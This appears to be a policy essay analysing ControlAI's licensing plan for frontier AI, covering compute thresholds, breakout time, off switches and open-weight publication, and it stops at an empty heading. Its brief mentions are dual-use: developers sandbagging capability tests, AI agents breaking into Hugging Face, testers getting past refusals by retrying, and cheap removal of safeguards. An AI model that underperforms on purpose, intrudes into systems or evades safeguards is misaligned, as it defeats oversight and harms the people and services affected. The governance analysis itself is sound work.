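More access would not help if developers wrote their safety cases to satisfy the regulator and learned nothing from them, a problem safety engineers call "paper safety". Feakins and colleagues discuss Greenblatt, a critic who thinks AI safety cases harm developers' reasoning and would rather developers concentrated on gathering evidence. They reply that making a proper safety case involves collecting evidence about risk throughout development. But they do find faults in existing AI safety cases. In one template, evidence accompanies the claim that there is no risk of novel cyberattack, but no argument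 connects the two.

Feakins and colleagues also oppose turning safety cases into rigid standards, which fits Miotti's wish to leave the method open. But the brief would let a regulator delete a developer's systems and pursue the developer criminally. With penalties that heavy, developers could fairly demand to know in advance what would count as a valid safety case.

A case may also stop being valid once a customer has the model. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) points out that the customer acquires the AI but not the monitoring and controls on which the developer's argument depends. It recommends that developers supply a list of the conditions under which their safety claims hold, as suppliers of railway and automotive components do. A publisher of open weights could also supply this list but could not make users meet the conditions.

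### Whether the rule would ban every general-purpose model

The obvious objection is that no current general-purpose model could pass, so requiring such evidence would in practice ban the whole technology. Miotti nearly concedes the premise when he says that nobody has yet bounded a general system. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) describes frontier AI partly by its potential to pose major risks that are "difficult to fully anticipate or constrain in advance". Giftson T, in the review of ControlAI's policies for Apart Research, proposed making the ban explicit through a moratorium on developing general AI until the tools for analysing it catch up.

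Miotti replies that other dangerous industries already work under this rule. Before building, engineers must know what load a bridge can bear and how a nuclear power plant might fail. If they built the way AI companies do, Miotti says, bridges would fall and power plants would explode all the time. On this view, the companies' inability to meet the standard is a reason to hold them to it, because they are unlikely to develop better methods while they can sell models without them. *Bounded AI might be viable*, an essay sympathetic to the approach, says that the biggest AI labs are not interested in systems that are safe because they are bounded.

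Voluntary promises have not filled the gap. Calvin criticizes Anthropic for abandoning its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop if it could not give enough assurance about risk. Amodei defends the change as necessary for flexibility. ControlAI's rule would take that flexibility away from every company at once, so a careful company would not lose ground to competitors under the same law.

The comparison with bridges and reactors supports a more lenient rule than the brief's wording suggests. A safety case in those industries shows that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting, not that it can never fail. A general-purpose model has no single use, so its developer would have to limit the settings in which it is used or argue that it is safe with respect to each dangerous capability separately. Some current models could probably meet that standard if the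 regulator specified how much risk it would accept.

*Keep the Future Human* suggests a different test that would not depend on proof. It sorts systems by autonomy, generality and capability, and treats those strong in only one as the least problematic, such as an automatic auction bidder, a small language model or the Go program AlphaGo. A regulator could apply this test today with fairly ordinary measurements. The agents that companies most want to sell are strong in all three, so the test would still count against them, but their developers would know that before spending money on training.

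## Licensing training runs, data centres and applications

For its general limit on intelligence, ControlAI starts with the amount of computation used to train a model, which is easier to measure than autonomy or generality. A developer can estimate this before training, so a regulator can decide who needs permission before the model exists. ControlAI's later brief proposes three licences: a training licence for companies that train large models, a compute licence for owners of large data centres, and an application licence for companies that build on licensed models.

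Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, illustrates a similar scheme with Microsoft and OpenAI. Microsoft would need a licence for its data centres, and OpenAI would need one licence to train a model in one of them and another to offer the model to customers. ControlAI's third licence instead applies to whoever builds on the model. The original developer's right to release the model depends on the safety justification.

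### The training licence

A developer would need this licence for any model that takes more than 10^25 FLOP to train. Applicants would submit detailed plans for reducing risk, in line with the commitments companies made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. The plans would include procedures for shutting down a system that poses an unacceptable risk. In its US version of the brief, ControlAI presents the same scheme as a matter of national security and product safety.

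Governments have used similar compute thresholds before. The EU's AI Act treats general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP as a systemic risk (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, *International Agreements on AI Safety*, 2025). President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to report on models above 10^26 FLOP, and California's vetoed bill SB 1047 would initially have used that figure too. ControlAI's main addition is the licence, since none of these measures required developers to get permission before training.

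A common way to estimate the number of operations in a training run is to multiply six by the number of parameters (adjustable numbers in the model) and by the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its V3 model, released in December 2024, used 37 billion parameters per token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. That comes to 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the threshold. DeepSeek would therefore not have needed a training licence, even though V3 rivalled Western models trained with far more computation.

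Most leading developers would need a licence. The research group Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models above 10^25 FLOP by June 2025, and estimated that the largest training runs that year used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, or 50 times the threshold. The number of such models has certainly grown since.

Small companies would mostly avoid the licensing requirement. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, can do about 10^15 operations a second, and developers typically get about 40 percent of that in training. A run of 10^25 FLOP therefore takes about seven million chip-hours, or about $14 million at $2 an hour. Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer* (2024) calls licensing impractical and anti-competitive, and prefers technical and behavioural standards enforced by a dedicated regulator. The competition objection is fairly weak at this threshold, since a company that can spend $14 million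 on one training run can afford to apply for a licence. The objection would become stronger if the regulator lowered the threshold to keep up with better training methods.

The brief seems to be looser than the full plan in one important way. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compare eight proposals for international agreements. For one by Miotti and colleagues, apparently an edition of *A Narrow Path* that they date to 2025, they list two levels:

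| | Total for a training run | Speed of the machines |
|---|---|---|
| Regulated above | 10^25 FLOP | 10^17 FLOP/s |
| Prohibited above | 10^27 FLOP | 10^19 FLOP/s |

ControlAI kept the lower level in the brief but left out the upper one. Under the brief, a licensed company could keep training larger models until the regulator objected or decided that the next one would be superintelligent. The upper level would have limited companies to training runs not much more than twice the size of the largest in 2025.

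That ceiling is a thousand times higher than the one Miotti first wanted. In 2023, *Taking control* recommended a moratorium above 10^24 FLOP, on the grounds that a higher limit might let a company build artificial general intelligence before anyone knew how to do it safely. The proposed ceiling has risen even though better methods have reduced the computation needed for any given ability. The likely reason is political, since a limit of 10^24 FLOP would outlaw products that millions of people already use, while one of 10^27 would mostly affect models that companies had not yet built.

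### The compute licence and breakout time

Cloud providers and data centres would need a compute licence if their hardware exceeded 10^17 FLOP/s, the speed of about 100 H100 chips. Those chips would have cost roughly $3 million in 2025, so the rule would cover many universities and medium-sized companies that never train a frontier model. "A Narrow Path" also doesn't specify the numerical precision at which speed is measured, which the law would have to settle. An H100 works about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with the 16-bit numbers assumed here, so the threshold could be 100 chips or 50.

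A site of that size poses little danger by itself. It would need about 3.2 years to reach 10^25 FLOP at full speed, or about eight years at a more realistic 40 percent of full speed.

The plan would limit the computing power of each data centre, as well as the size of each training run, to lengthen the time someone who abandons the rules would need to train a prohibited model with the machines they already have. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Miotti called this "breakout time", a term from nuclear arms control for how long a state would need to produce enough material for a bomb. Anyone who wanted to cheat would have to smuggle in more chips or keep training for years, which would give inspectors time to notice. Miotti stressed that governments could impose these limits immediately, without new monitoring technology.

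The two levels that Koopmanschap and Barten list fit this idea well, because both give the same breakout time. The table shows how long sites of different sizes would take at 40 percent of full speed:

| Computing power of the site | Approximate number of H100s | Time to reach 10^25 FLOP | Time to reach 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^17 FLOP/s | 100 | 8 years | 790 years |
| 10^18 FLOP/s | 1,000 | 9.5 months | 79 years |
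| 10^19 FLOP/s | 10,000 | 29 days | 8 years |
| 1.45 × 10^20 FLOP/s | 145,000 | 2 days | 200 days |

An unlicensed site would take eight years to train a model that needs a licence, and the largest licensed site would take eight years to train a prohibited one. An operator with a site between those sizes could secretly train a model of 10^25 FLOP within months or weeks, so the regulator would need to know who was using the machines.

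Miotti called the limit per data centre "pretty high", but the biggest companies would disagree if it is 10^19 FLOP/s. The last row of the table describes roughly the site a developer would need to complete a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP in 100 days. That site has more than 14 times the permitted computing power, so its owner would have to remove most of the chips, or switch them off and let inspectors verify that they stayed off.

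That would be hard to reconcile with the group's more recent tone. In *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, Leahy and Alfour write for ControlAI that it does not support a ban on new data centres in the US, because a ban would not directly address the risks and companies could still build dangerous AI. They would rather prohibit superintelligence itself. A cap on size would still allow many smaller sites, but for a company that had just paid for a very large one, it would have much the same effect as a ban.

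Licensed operators would also have to track their hardware and know their customers, as banks do. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, explain that cloud companies could do this fairly easily because they already bill customers for chip-hours, which they can convert into total operations. An order for seven million H100-hours would clearly signal that the customer might need a training licence. A customer could hide such an order by splitting it equally among ten providers, each of which would see only 700,000 hours, so the providers would have to report to a regulator who added up the figures.

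The regulator would first have to find the chips. According to Epoch AI figures cited by Koopmanschap and Barten, 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips can be traced to the company that owns them. The other 4.5 million include chips in China and chips belonging to smaller companies, and the owners of hundreds of thousands or even millions are unknown. Satellites can reliably spot data centres above about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. The regulator could therefore use them to catch someone breaking the cap of 10^19 FLOP/s, but not to find a site with 100 chips.

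A national regulator would need sales records to find chips whose owners don't report them. Koopmanschap and Barten credit "A Narrow Path" with a register of where chips are, but not with tracking chips from the factory, which several of the other proposals include. A government adopting the plan should add this tracking so that the register doesn't depend on owners coming forward.

### The application licence

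The third licence is for developers who build applications with a licensed model. ControlAI wants it to ensure that a model still meets the safety rules after someone modifies it, particularly if the changes make it more capable. Approval would be automatic for applications that do not significantly increase the model's capability.

For most applicants, the licence would amount to registration. An accounting company that used a licensed model to answer tax questions would only have to fill in a form. A company that trained the same model further on computer security, gave it hacking tools and let it work unsupervised for days would need a proper review.

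For applications between these cases, the regulator would have to define a significant increase in capability. Measuring an increase would require testing the original model and the application on the same tasks, which the regulator could not do for every company that uses a chatbot's programming interface. In practice, developers would declare their own increases and the regulator would check a sample. That is a sensible way to handle very many harmless applications, but it depends on developers recognising when they have made a dangerous improvement.

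The regulator would also have to consider software that lets a model plan, use tools and check its own answers, since this can make the model much more capable without changing its weights. A licence that covered only further training would not cover such software. ControlAI's wording could be read to include it, because it refers to applications as well as modifications.

### When a model outperforms remote workers

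A developer can build a strong model without reaching the training threshold, as DeepSeek did with V3. *A Narrow Path* has a second trigger for such cases, which Miotti described in the Future of Life Institute interview. Testers would compare an AI with remote workers. If the AI performed better, the regulator would treat it as if it had crossed a compute threshold, however little compute it had used.

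Miotti chose human performance because people can develop AI. A system that could do everything people do could presumably develop AI too, and much faster. Remote workers are also a fair comparison because they work entirely through a computer.

Docker suggested that the evidence might appear by itself if AIs started to win contracts on the websites where companies hire remote workers. Those websites would be cheap to monitor, but the evidence would appear only after a developer had released the model. An AI might also win contracts because it cost less, even if its work was worse. Miotti wanted governments to develop formal tests, and accepted that the first attempts would be imperfect.

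Those tests would require difficult choices about which jobs to include and how to weight them. These choices would affect the outcome because AI's abilities are uneven, as the mixed results of OpenAI's agents showed. Developers would also have a reason to want their models to do badly, so the regulator would have to run the tests itself and try hard to get the best performance out of each model.

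Scholefield and colleagues discuss a related argument by the researcher Luca Righetti. A model that fails a test for a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous, since a model that can answer questions about biology may still be unable to help a novice make a weapon. How much a false alarm matters depends on which threshold the model is treated as having crossed, which Miotti didn't specify. The developer would have to apply for a licence if it were the licensing threshold, but could lose the model if it were the prohibition.

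The timing is also a problem, because a developer applies for a training licence before training but can take the remote-worker test only with a model that already exists. A developer could therefore train a model legally and find out afterwards that it needed a licence. The law would have to specify whether the developer could keep using the model while the regulator decided. The safest rule would let the developer store the model but run it only for tests.

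In the brief, ControlAI mentions "general intelligence benchmarks" alongside the compute thresholds, but not remote workers. A government working only from the brief would have to come up with this trigger itself.

### The regulator and the off switch

ControlAI proposes turning national AI safety institutes into independent regulators. Each would have an AI Safety Board, advised on new capabilities and risks by a Scientific Advisory Group. The board would set the thresholds and define which capabilities matter for licensing, and it could order the shutdown of models or applications. It could also lower a threshold without waiting for parliament, and a scheme that depends on computing power needs that flexibility. But the board would have power over some of the world's most valuable companies, and the brief contains no procedure for appeal.

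The penalties in the 2024 plan go beyond the deletion and prosecution in the brief. A regulator could stop a whole project, permanently revoke a licence or have a team fired. In extreme cases, it could dissolve the company and auction its assets. It would have to exclude the model weights from the auction, because whoever bought them would have the dangerous model.

In the US, which has no such law, the Trump administration applied export controls to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models in June 2026 and forced the company to withdraw them from public access, according to the Center for American Progress. The think tank calls this use of export controls unprecedented. In August, the administration reportedly finished a voluntary framework for frontier developers but did not publish it. Under ControlAI's plan, companies would at least know the thresholds and conditions in advance.

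Under *A Narrow Path*, the company that develops a model or provides its computing power would operate the off switch. One reader, commenting on the plan's launch post, worried that these companies would hesitate to use it because a shutdown would be costly and painful for them. The reader suggested giving the switch to the regulator and letting companies sue for damages if it was used needlessly. In a later edit, the reader concluded that the plan was probably meant to work this way, through hardware controls, with companies handling shutdowns only until those controls were common.

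*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that neither enforcement built into hardware nor on-chip metering of computation yet meets the standard governments would need, and it could be a long time before they do. Until hardware can enforce a regulator's order, someone at the data centre has to carry it out. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that this can be simple, because an operator can cut the power to a whole facility from a single point.

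The reader's suggestion is good for emergencies and doesn't need special chips. A regulator could station an inspector at the largest sites with the legal authority to cut the power. Going further and giving the regulator a remote switch for every large data centre in the country would be risky, since anyone who hacked it could turn them all off. A faster switch also wouldn't have helped much in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents spent several days breaking into Hugging Face. People could have stopped them at any time if they had noticed and understood what was happening.

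### How long compute thresholds would work

Computing power has advantages as a basis for regulation. Scholefield and colleagues quote researchers who call it "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable". Parameter counts are harder to monitor, and there is no standard way to measure the quality of training data, although Miotti and colleagues consider data promising enough to plan further work on it. Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) still describes training compute as an imperfect proxy for risk. Some models trained with a lot of it are harmless, and some trained with little may be dangerous.

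"A Narrow Path" also warns that better algorithms make training compute a worse proxy for ability over time. If the compute needed for a given ability halves every year, a fairly cautious assumption, the eight-year breakout time falls to one year after three years. After 20 years, the period that ControlAI wants its plan to cover, the compute needed is about a million times smaller. Developers could then match a model that takes 10^27 FLOP today with 10^21 FLOP, which a single H100 could do in a month.

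Progress may not continue at that rate for so long. The caps would limit the large experiments that researchers often need to find better methods, and the ban on AI improving AI should also slow them down. But even if the computing power needed halved only every two years, it would fall about a thousandfold in 20 years, cutting the eight-year breakout time to about three days.

The obvious response is to keep lowering the thresholds. An earlier treaty proposal that Miotti co-wrote would have had countries review them at least once a year, and Scholefield and colleagues report that Heim and Koessler favour revising them as often as every couple of months. A regulator can lower the limit on training runs by publishing a new number. To preserve the breakout time, though, it would have to lower the limit on data centres by the same proportion, and each halving would require owners to remove half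 of their chips. The regulator would also have to find ever smaller sites. Koopmanschap and Barten expect enforcement to fail first at these sites, because they look like ordinary buildings.

A developer could also get round the training threshold by training a model like o1 just below 10^25 FLOP and making up the difference with more computation when the model is used. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, argues that governments have largely based their rules on the assumption that more capable models come from larger pretraining runs, just as companies are turning to reasoning at the time of use instead. Regulators also disagree about whether to count the later stages of training, which now make up a larger share of the training process.

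Docker asked whether this would invalidate the whole approach. Miotti replied that it "challenges it, but it doesn't invalidate it". The compute licence partly supports that answer, because it counts what the machines can do, whether their owner uses them for training or for answering questions. But the regulator learns from it only who is using them. Keep the Future Human goes further, limiting a system to 10^20 FLOP/s while running as well as 10^27 FLOP for training. ControlAI could add a similar limit on running systems without changing the rest of its scheme.

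Developers could also split a training run into parts. Docker gave the example of a million chips spread over 100 data centres. If each site had 10,000 H100s, none would break the cap, but together they could reach 10^27 FLOP in 29 days. Miotti answered that slow connections between distant sites make such runs inefficient, and that countries would have to monitor and punish violations. The inefficiency alone is not enough protection, because even if slow connections wasted three-quarters of the computing power, the run would take less than four months, compared with eight years at one site. The breakout time therefore holds only if the regulator can detect that the sites are working together.

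A subtler method is to split the work over time. A developer could train several models below the threshold and merge them, or train one model on text that another produced. Keep the Future Human addresses this by defining training compute to include the computation behind everything that went into a model, including data preparation, fine-tuning and the output of earlier AIs, back to the point where a person made a significant change. ControlAI's brief has no such rule. Adding one would close the gap in principle, but developers would need records covering several generations of models and would dispute which human changes were significant.

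ControlAI does not claim that compute thresholds are enough on their own. Miotti called for "defense in depth", in which the remote-worker test is meant to catch unexpectedly capable models, and the bans on self-improvement, breakout and unbounded AI apply regardless of the size of the training run. He also said that ControlAI had written these conditions so that they would still apply if the industry started building AI differently.

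This is a good answer to the objection that thresholds are useless because they can't last. A government could enforce thresholds sooner than any other part of the plan, and at first they would restrain the few companies that can afford the largest runs. But the other safeguards depend on tests and safety arguments that are much less mature than counting operations. If the necessary computation halves every year, governments would have only a few years to make those safeguards work before the thresholds stopped providing much warning.

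## Applying the plan to the publication of model weights

Most of ControlAI's rules work only if a regulator can give orders to whoever runs a model. Once a developer publishes the weights, the people running the model could be anywhere, and neither the developer nor the regulator knows who they are.

ControlAI's shorter documents for policymakers do not address the publication of model weights. The summary of *A Narrow Path* and the licensing brief do not mention weights. Neither does *Response to Office of Science and Technology Policy RFI* (2025), which ControlAI sent to the US government for its AI Action Plan and which repeats the licences and bans. Miotti discussed publication only when Docker asked about non-proliferation, the first condition of the international Phase 1. A country that had carried out only Phase 0 would have to judge each release by its licences and bans, which are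 much better suited to companies that keep control of their models than to companies that give up control by publishing the weights.

### Miotti's position on open weights

Docker asked whether non-proliferation would limit open-sourcing. Miotti distinguished open weights from open source, then answered that "for sufficiently powerful AI systems, we cannot have them spread" ungoverned across the planet. The world's eight billion people include terrorists, sociopaths and the leaders of rogue states. If everyone can get a system capable of causing a catastrophe, these people can get it too, and governments would have to find some way to take it back.

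Miotti objects to the spread of dangerous models in any form, but he did not say how dangerous a model must be before its developer may no longer publish it. The regulator's AI Safety Board could presumably decide this. The blogger Scott Alexander writes in *Open Questions On Open Weights* that the few people who propose policies incompatible with open-weight AI treat its loss as collateral damage, a description that fits ControlAI fairly well.

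ControlAI has not explained how its rules would apply to particular releases. The table's middle column gives ControlAI's stated rules, and the last column gives inferences from them.

| Case | What ControlAI states | What seems to follow |
|---|---|---|
| A company publishes a model trained with 10^26 FLOP | The company needs a training licence, a shutdown procedure and a safety case | Unrestricted publication would almost certainly be illegal |
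| A developer publishes a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP | No training licence, but the bans still apply | Easy to justify for a weak or narrow model, very hard for the best open models |
| Someone modifies a published model | An application licence if the original was licensed, with automatic approval unless capability rises significantly | Many people would never apply, and removing safeguards might count as harmless |
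| People already have copies | The regulator can order a shutdown and delete a developer's systems | The order would reach large hosting companies but not every private copy |

### A company that wants to publish a large model

Suppose a company wants to train a general-purpose model with 10^26 FLOP and publish the weights. That is ten times the licensing threshold and a tenth of the amount that the longer plan reportedly prohibits, so the company may train the model if the regulator approves.

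To get the licence, a developer must have a procedure for shutting down a system that poses an unacceptable risk. It can promise this while it holds the only copies of the weights. Anthropic's withdrawal of Fable and Mythos in June 2026 was a shutdown of this kind. The US order covered only foreign nationals' access, according to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, but to comply Anthropic disabled both models for every customer. It could do so because customers used the models through a service and did not have the weights. If Anthropic had published the weights, complying with the same order would have closed the service but left every downloaded copy working.

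The company might reply that it needs a shutdown procedure only for unacceptable risks, and that its model poses none. ControlAI's wording allows this argument, but the regulator's decision would then depend entirely on the safety justification, and the regulator could not correct a mistake once the weights were published.

In that justification, the company must argue that the model will not use any capability of concern. A company that keeps its weights can cite its filters, its monitoring and its power to ban users. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that these measures require control over access to the model. A publisher can still train its model to refuse harmful requests, but people who have the weights can often undo that training easily, and sometimes they don't need to. When DeepSeek's V4-Pro refused some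 of the institute's hacking tasks, the testers got past the refusals by trying again a few times.

The publisher would therefore have to show that the model lacks the dangerous ability and that strangers could not cheaply add it. A commenter on the LessWrong post *We Have No Plan for Preventing Loss of Control in Open Models* points out that people can draw out abilities latent in published weights much later, after frontier models have acquired them, citing Llama-3-405B, an open-weight model from Meta that people can now fine-tune extremely cheaply. The publisher's argument would have to hold against training methods that nobody has invented yet. With a closed model, the regulator could reopen the case whenever a new method appeared.

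The publisher would have a better chance if the model had never learned the dangerous material. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes an AI developer's research into whether dangerous capabilities can be separated from general intelligence. If a developer could remove a model's knowledge of virology before release, someone who downloaded the model would have to teach it virology again. The regulator could test how hard that was by hiring experts to try. The test would be demanding but fair, and it would give open developers a specific goal.

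The ban on breakout is hard to apply to published models. ControlAI says that a system must not be able to escape its "designated" environment, but people who download a published model can run it wherever they choose. The brief also lists "unauthorised replication" among the capabilities to prohibit. That probably would not prohibit publication itself, since people would be copying the model with its developer's permission.

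Anyone who builds an application on the model needs an application licence. In the US version, ControlAI also wants applicants to declare each application's purpose and sector. The plan puts these duties on application builders and does not say that the original developer must enforce them. The developer could limit the download to licence holders, but any of them could pass the files on, and foreign users might have no regulator to apply to. The plan also does not make clear whether people need a licence to run the model at home without building anything for others.

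The compute licence would not help the regulator find these users. Sixteen H100 chips can run most of the large open models but have only about a sixth of the computing power that requires a licence.

These rules would let the company train its model and sell access to it, but almost certainly not publish the weights. ControlAI should say so explicitly. Otherwise the company might spend about $140 million on chip time before learning that it could not publish, or it might publish because no rule clearly forbade it. LawAI's *Insuring Emerging Risks From AI* describes a clearer scheme, in which the US government would license AI hardware, the creation of frontier systems and, separately, their dissemination. ControlAI's plan has rough equivalents of the first two licenses, and a government could add the third without changing the rest.

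In the US, a publication licence could face a constitutional challenge. According to *Governing AI R&D* (2025), if model software counts as protected speech, a licensing scheme needs clear standards, prompt decisions and court review. The government would then have to add the appeal procedure that ControlAI's brief lacks.

### A model below the training threshold

A developer that trains a model with less than 10^25 FLOP needs no training licence, and people who build on that model need no application licence, because application licences cover only the use of licensed models. These rules would exempt some of the best open models. Epoch AI estimates that training took 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP for Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, 4.9 × 10^24 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, and 4.2 × 10^24 for DeepSeek-V3.2.

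These models are small in training compute but not in capability. On Epoch AI's index of general capability, Kimi K2.5 scores 148.2, compared with 150.0 for OpenAI's GPT-5, which came out less than six months earlier. The margins of error overlap. GPT-5 took about 11 times as much compute to train, according to an estimate that Epoch AI calls speculative.

The bans still apply below the threshold, including the ban on systems without a safety case. Read literally, that ban would require a safety case even from a student who wanted to post a small model that recognises birdsong, though a paragraph explaining what the model does should be enough. Moonshot would find it almost as hard to make a safety case for Kimi K2.5 as the company with the 10^26 FLOP model would for its own, because strangers could modify Kimi K2.5 just as freely.

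The publisher of a strong open model can therefore learn very little from the training threshold about whether it may publish. It could learn more from the 2024 plan's comparison with remote workers, but only if the model were tested before its weights went online. A sensible rule would exempt models that are clearly weak or narrow and require tests of any other model before publication, regardless of its training compute.

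### Someone who modifies a published model

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further, usually on a much smaller set of data. ControlAI's plan would automatically approve modified versions that are not significantly more capable, but this rule misses the removal of safeguards, the change most likely to worry a regulator. Training a model to stop refusing requests adds no new knowledge to it, so its scores on ability tests might hardly change. ControlAI does say that modified models must continue to comply with safety regulations, and the regulator could use this requirement to refuse approval. The plan would be better if it stated explicitly that removing a safeguard requires a full review.

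Few people who remove safeguards for criminal purposes would apply for a licence. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* notes that modifying an open model to behave in unintended ways takes little expertise or money. The application licence would mostly govern companies that sell products openly. It would still be useful, because these companies can spread a dangerous modification to far more users than one person can.

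The ban on AI improving AI would also affect ordinary fine-tuning. Many developers use distillation, in which they train one model on another's outputs. Like training on human feedback, this appears to fall under the ban, even when the stronger model's developer permits it. A small company that used a large open model to train a cheap one for answering customers' emails could be breaking the law. ControlAI probably does not intend this, and setting a minimum size, which the ban needs anyway, would fix it.

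### A model that people have already downloaded

The regulator could use its powers of shutdown and deletion to make the developer of a published model remove its files, and to make websites and cloud companies in the country remove their copies. This would reduce use of the model somewhat, because many people use large open models through a hosting company rather than on their own machines.

It would not recover the private copies or the copies abroad. Even technology companies that oppose restrictions accept this. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter with many signatories, concedes that released weights are beyond the original developer's control and that modified versions are difficult to trace or reverse.

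To go further, a government would need to make possession of the weights a crime, which ControlAI has not proposed. People who had downloaded a model legally would then have to delete it, and the police would need some way to find those who didn't. The government could instead accept that existing models will remain in circulation and concentrate on stronger ones. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes something similar. It would limit training and research to stop dangerous advances, while preserving access to current, beneficial applications. For models no more dangerous than today's, accepting their circulation seems much better, since searching for private copies would be very intrusive and would still miss some.

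### Surveillance and authoritarian control

Miotti sees this problem as a reason to act before publication. He says he understands good-faith worries about overreach and global surveillance, but he thinks that the more widely powerful AI spreads, the more surveillance a stable society will need. If every house contained something as dangerous as a nuclear weapon, people would have to choose between much closer monitoring and nuclear war. Miotti would rather keep the technology in a few places that governments can easily oversee, so that everyone else keeps most of their privacy.

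The argument is convincing for a model that really is that dangerous. A regulator has to deal with perhaps a few dozen developers to prevent publication, but reversing it would require searching the computers of people who may have done nothing wrong.

The argument does not justify restricting models that governments would never need to recover, because blocking a harmless model imposes controls now without avoiding any surveillance later. Carnegie Endowment (2024) found that, for the vast majority of models released by then, the known harms of broad public access had not exceeded the apparent benefits, but it accepted that some future models might require more restrictive release.

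Also, restricting publication would only postpone the need for surveillance. As training methods improve, people could eventually train a dangerous model on a few chips even if nobody had ever published one, and governments would then face the choice Miotti hopes to avoid. The delay is valuable if scientists use it to improve control and defences, as the plan intends.

Docker objected more broadly that international institutions that decide what everyone on Earth may build would have a degree of authoritarian control that some people consider unacceptable, perhaps worse than the risk from superintelligence. Miotti replied that nobody is allowed to build nuclear or biological weapons in their backyard, and that people are glad of this. He acknowledged a trade-off between security and proliferation, but thought that letting anyone develop superintelligence would probably kill everyone.

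Miotti is right that a free society can ban some technologies. But a ban on private nuclear weapons takes nothing useful away from ordinary people, whereas many people and businesses have good uses for a powerful general-purpose model. The nuclear ban also leaves officials little discretion, because it is clear what counts as a nuclear weapon. Under ControlAI's brief, officials would decide which abilities are dangerous and could change their minds. That makes appeals, published reasons and narrow definitions more important here than in nuclear law.

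The nuclear comparison is also relevant to whether control can work. Miotti argues that AI depends on computing power as nuclear bombs depend on uranium and plutonium, and that large data centres are easy to monitor. In *We Need AI Treaties*, the Center for Humane Technology notes that when five countries had nuclear weapons, Robert Oppenheimer thought it was 20 years too late to stop their spread. More than 60 years later, only nine countries have them, which it attributes largely to technology for checking that countries kept their promises.

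This history gives some hope for limiting training, but much less for recovering published models. A country that steals a bomb design still needs uranium, whereas someone who downloads a trained model already has the product of the computation that went into it and can copy it at almost no cost. The comparison therefore supports Miotti's view that governments must act before publication, but it offers little guidance on what they can do afterwards.

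Miotti adds that a nuclear weapon does nothing until someone uses it, whereas companies are building AI to act on its own. An open model could therefore cause harm even if its user meant none. *We Have No Plan for Preventing Loss of Control in Open Models* argues that the risk of losing control of systems that people build from open models is at least as severe as the risk inside AI companies, and much harder to reduce. Alexander is less worried. He points out that nobody yet knows how to align AI, so hobbyists are not undermining control that the big companies already have. If the companies did solve the problem, he thinks their lead of about six months over open models would limit the threat.

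### The July 2026 letter and Amodei's reply

ControlAI's rules would leave the most capable models with a small number of licensed companies. The best-known recent case against such an arrangement is a letter organised by Microsoft and dated 24 July 2026. PPC Land's *Anthropic faces open weights ban accusations as 77 firms sign letter* traces the dispute to reports that parts of the Trump administration were considering restrictions on Chinese models. The signatories were not responding to ControlAI. Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) reports that 235 companies had signed by early August, with OpenAI among the later ones. BetaKit's *The new AI battle line is drawn* reports that Anthropic was the only top North American AI lab that had not signed.

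The signatories argue that open weights let start-ups, universities and public institutions use advanced models without training their own or paying frontier prices. Customers can adapt a model, keep their data private and avoid dependence on one supplier. They also think a few closed models would leave critical technology with a few providers and create single points of failure. Outsiders may be unable to detect when a closed model fails or an attacker breaches it, whereas many independent researchers can look for faults in an open one.

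Many of the signatories have a commercial interest because they sell chips, cloud services or software to people who use open models. Their worry about concentrated power is still a serious objection to ControlAI's plan. A regulator that licensed three companies and refused to let anyone else publish weights would give those three a great deal of influence. The plan would partly offset this by also limiting what the licensed companies may build, which a ban on open weights alone would not do.

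Some people who want to slow AI down also want to avoid concentrating power. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports on a plan by Daniel Kokotajlo, Thomas Larsen and four others to delay superintelligence by perhaps a decade. Their plan would slow research, require more transparency from AI companies, and spread power across more companies and countries. ControlAI's plan could borrow from this by requiring licensed companies to offer access on fair terms and to let independent researchers study their weights under secure conditions. This would allow safety research that needs the weights, including some of AISI's work, without requiring their publication.

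In a reply Anthropic published on 27 July, Dario Amodei wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. He called models without dangerous capabilities a public good, and agreed that open weights widen access, give customers more control and strengthen competition in at least some uses. He thought a ban on American companies using Chinese models would do nothing about misuse, because people planning attacks are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses.

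The signatories argue that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use, but Amodei thinks it at least as likely that wide access will help attackers more. He gives biology as an example. A sufficiently capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon using widely available materials, while defending against it would take years even in the best case. The signatories have a stronger argument in computer security, where a defender can sometimes fix a flaw within days.

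Amodei wants mandatory tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before the release of any sufficiently capable model, open or closed. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt. A developer could presumably publish a model under this rule if the tests found no serious danger, whereas ControlAI's rule would require a convincing argument that the danger is absent and forbid deployment if the danger remained uncertain.

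For closed models, testing may be enough in many cases, because a company can withdraw a model if the tests missed something. ControlAI's stricter rule is easiest to defend when weights are published. *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks* criticises Amodei on a related point, arguing that nearly all the defences he proposed in an essay assume that bad actors do not have the weights. Testing before release avoids part of this criticism only if developers are barred from publishing a model that fails, and Amodei does not say in his reply what would happen to such a model.

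### Releasing a model in stages

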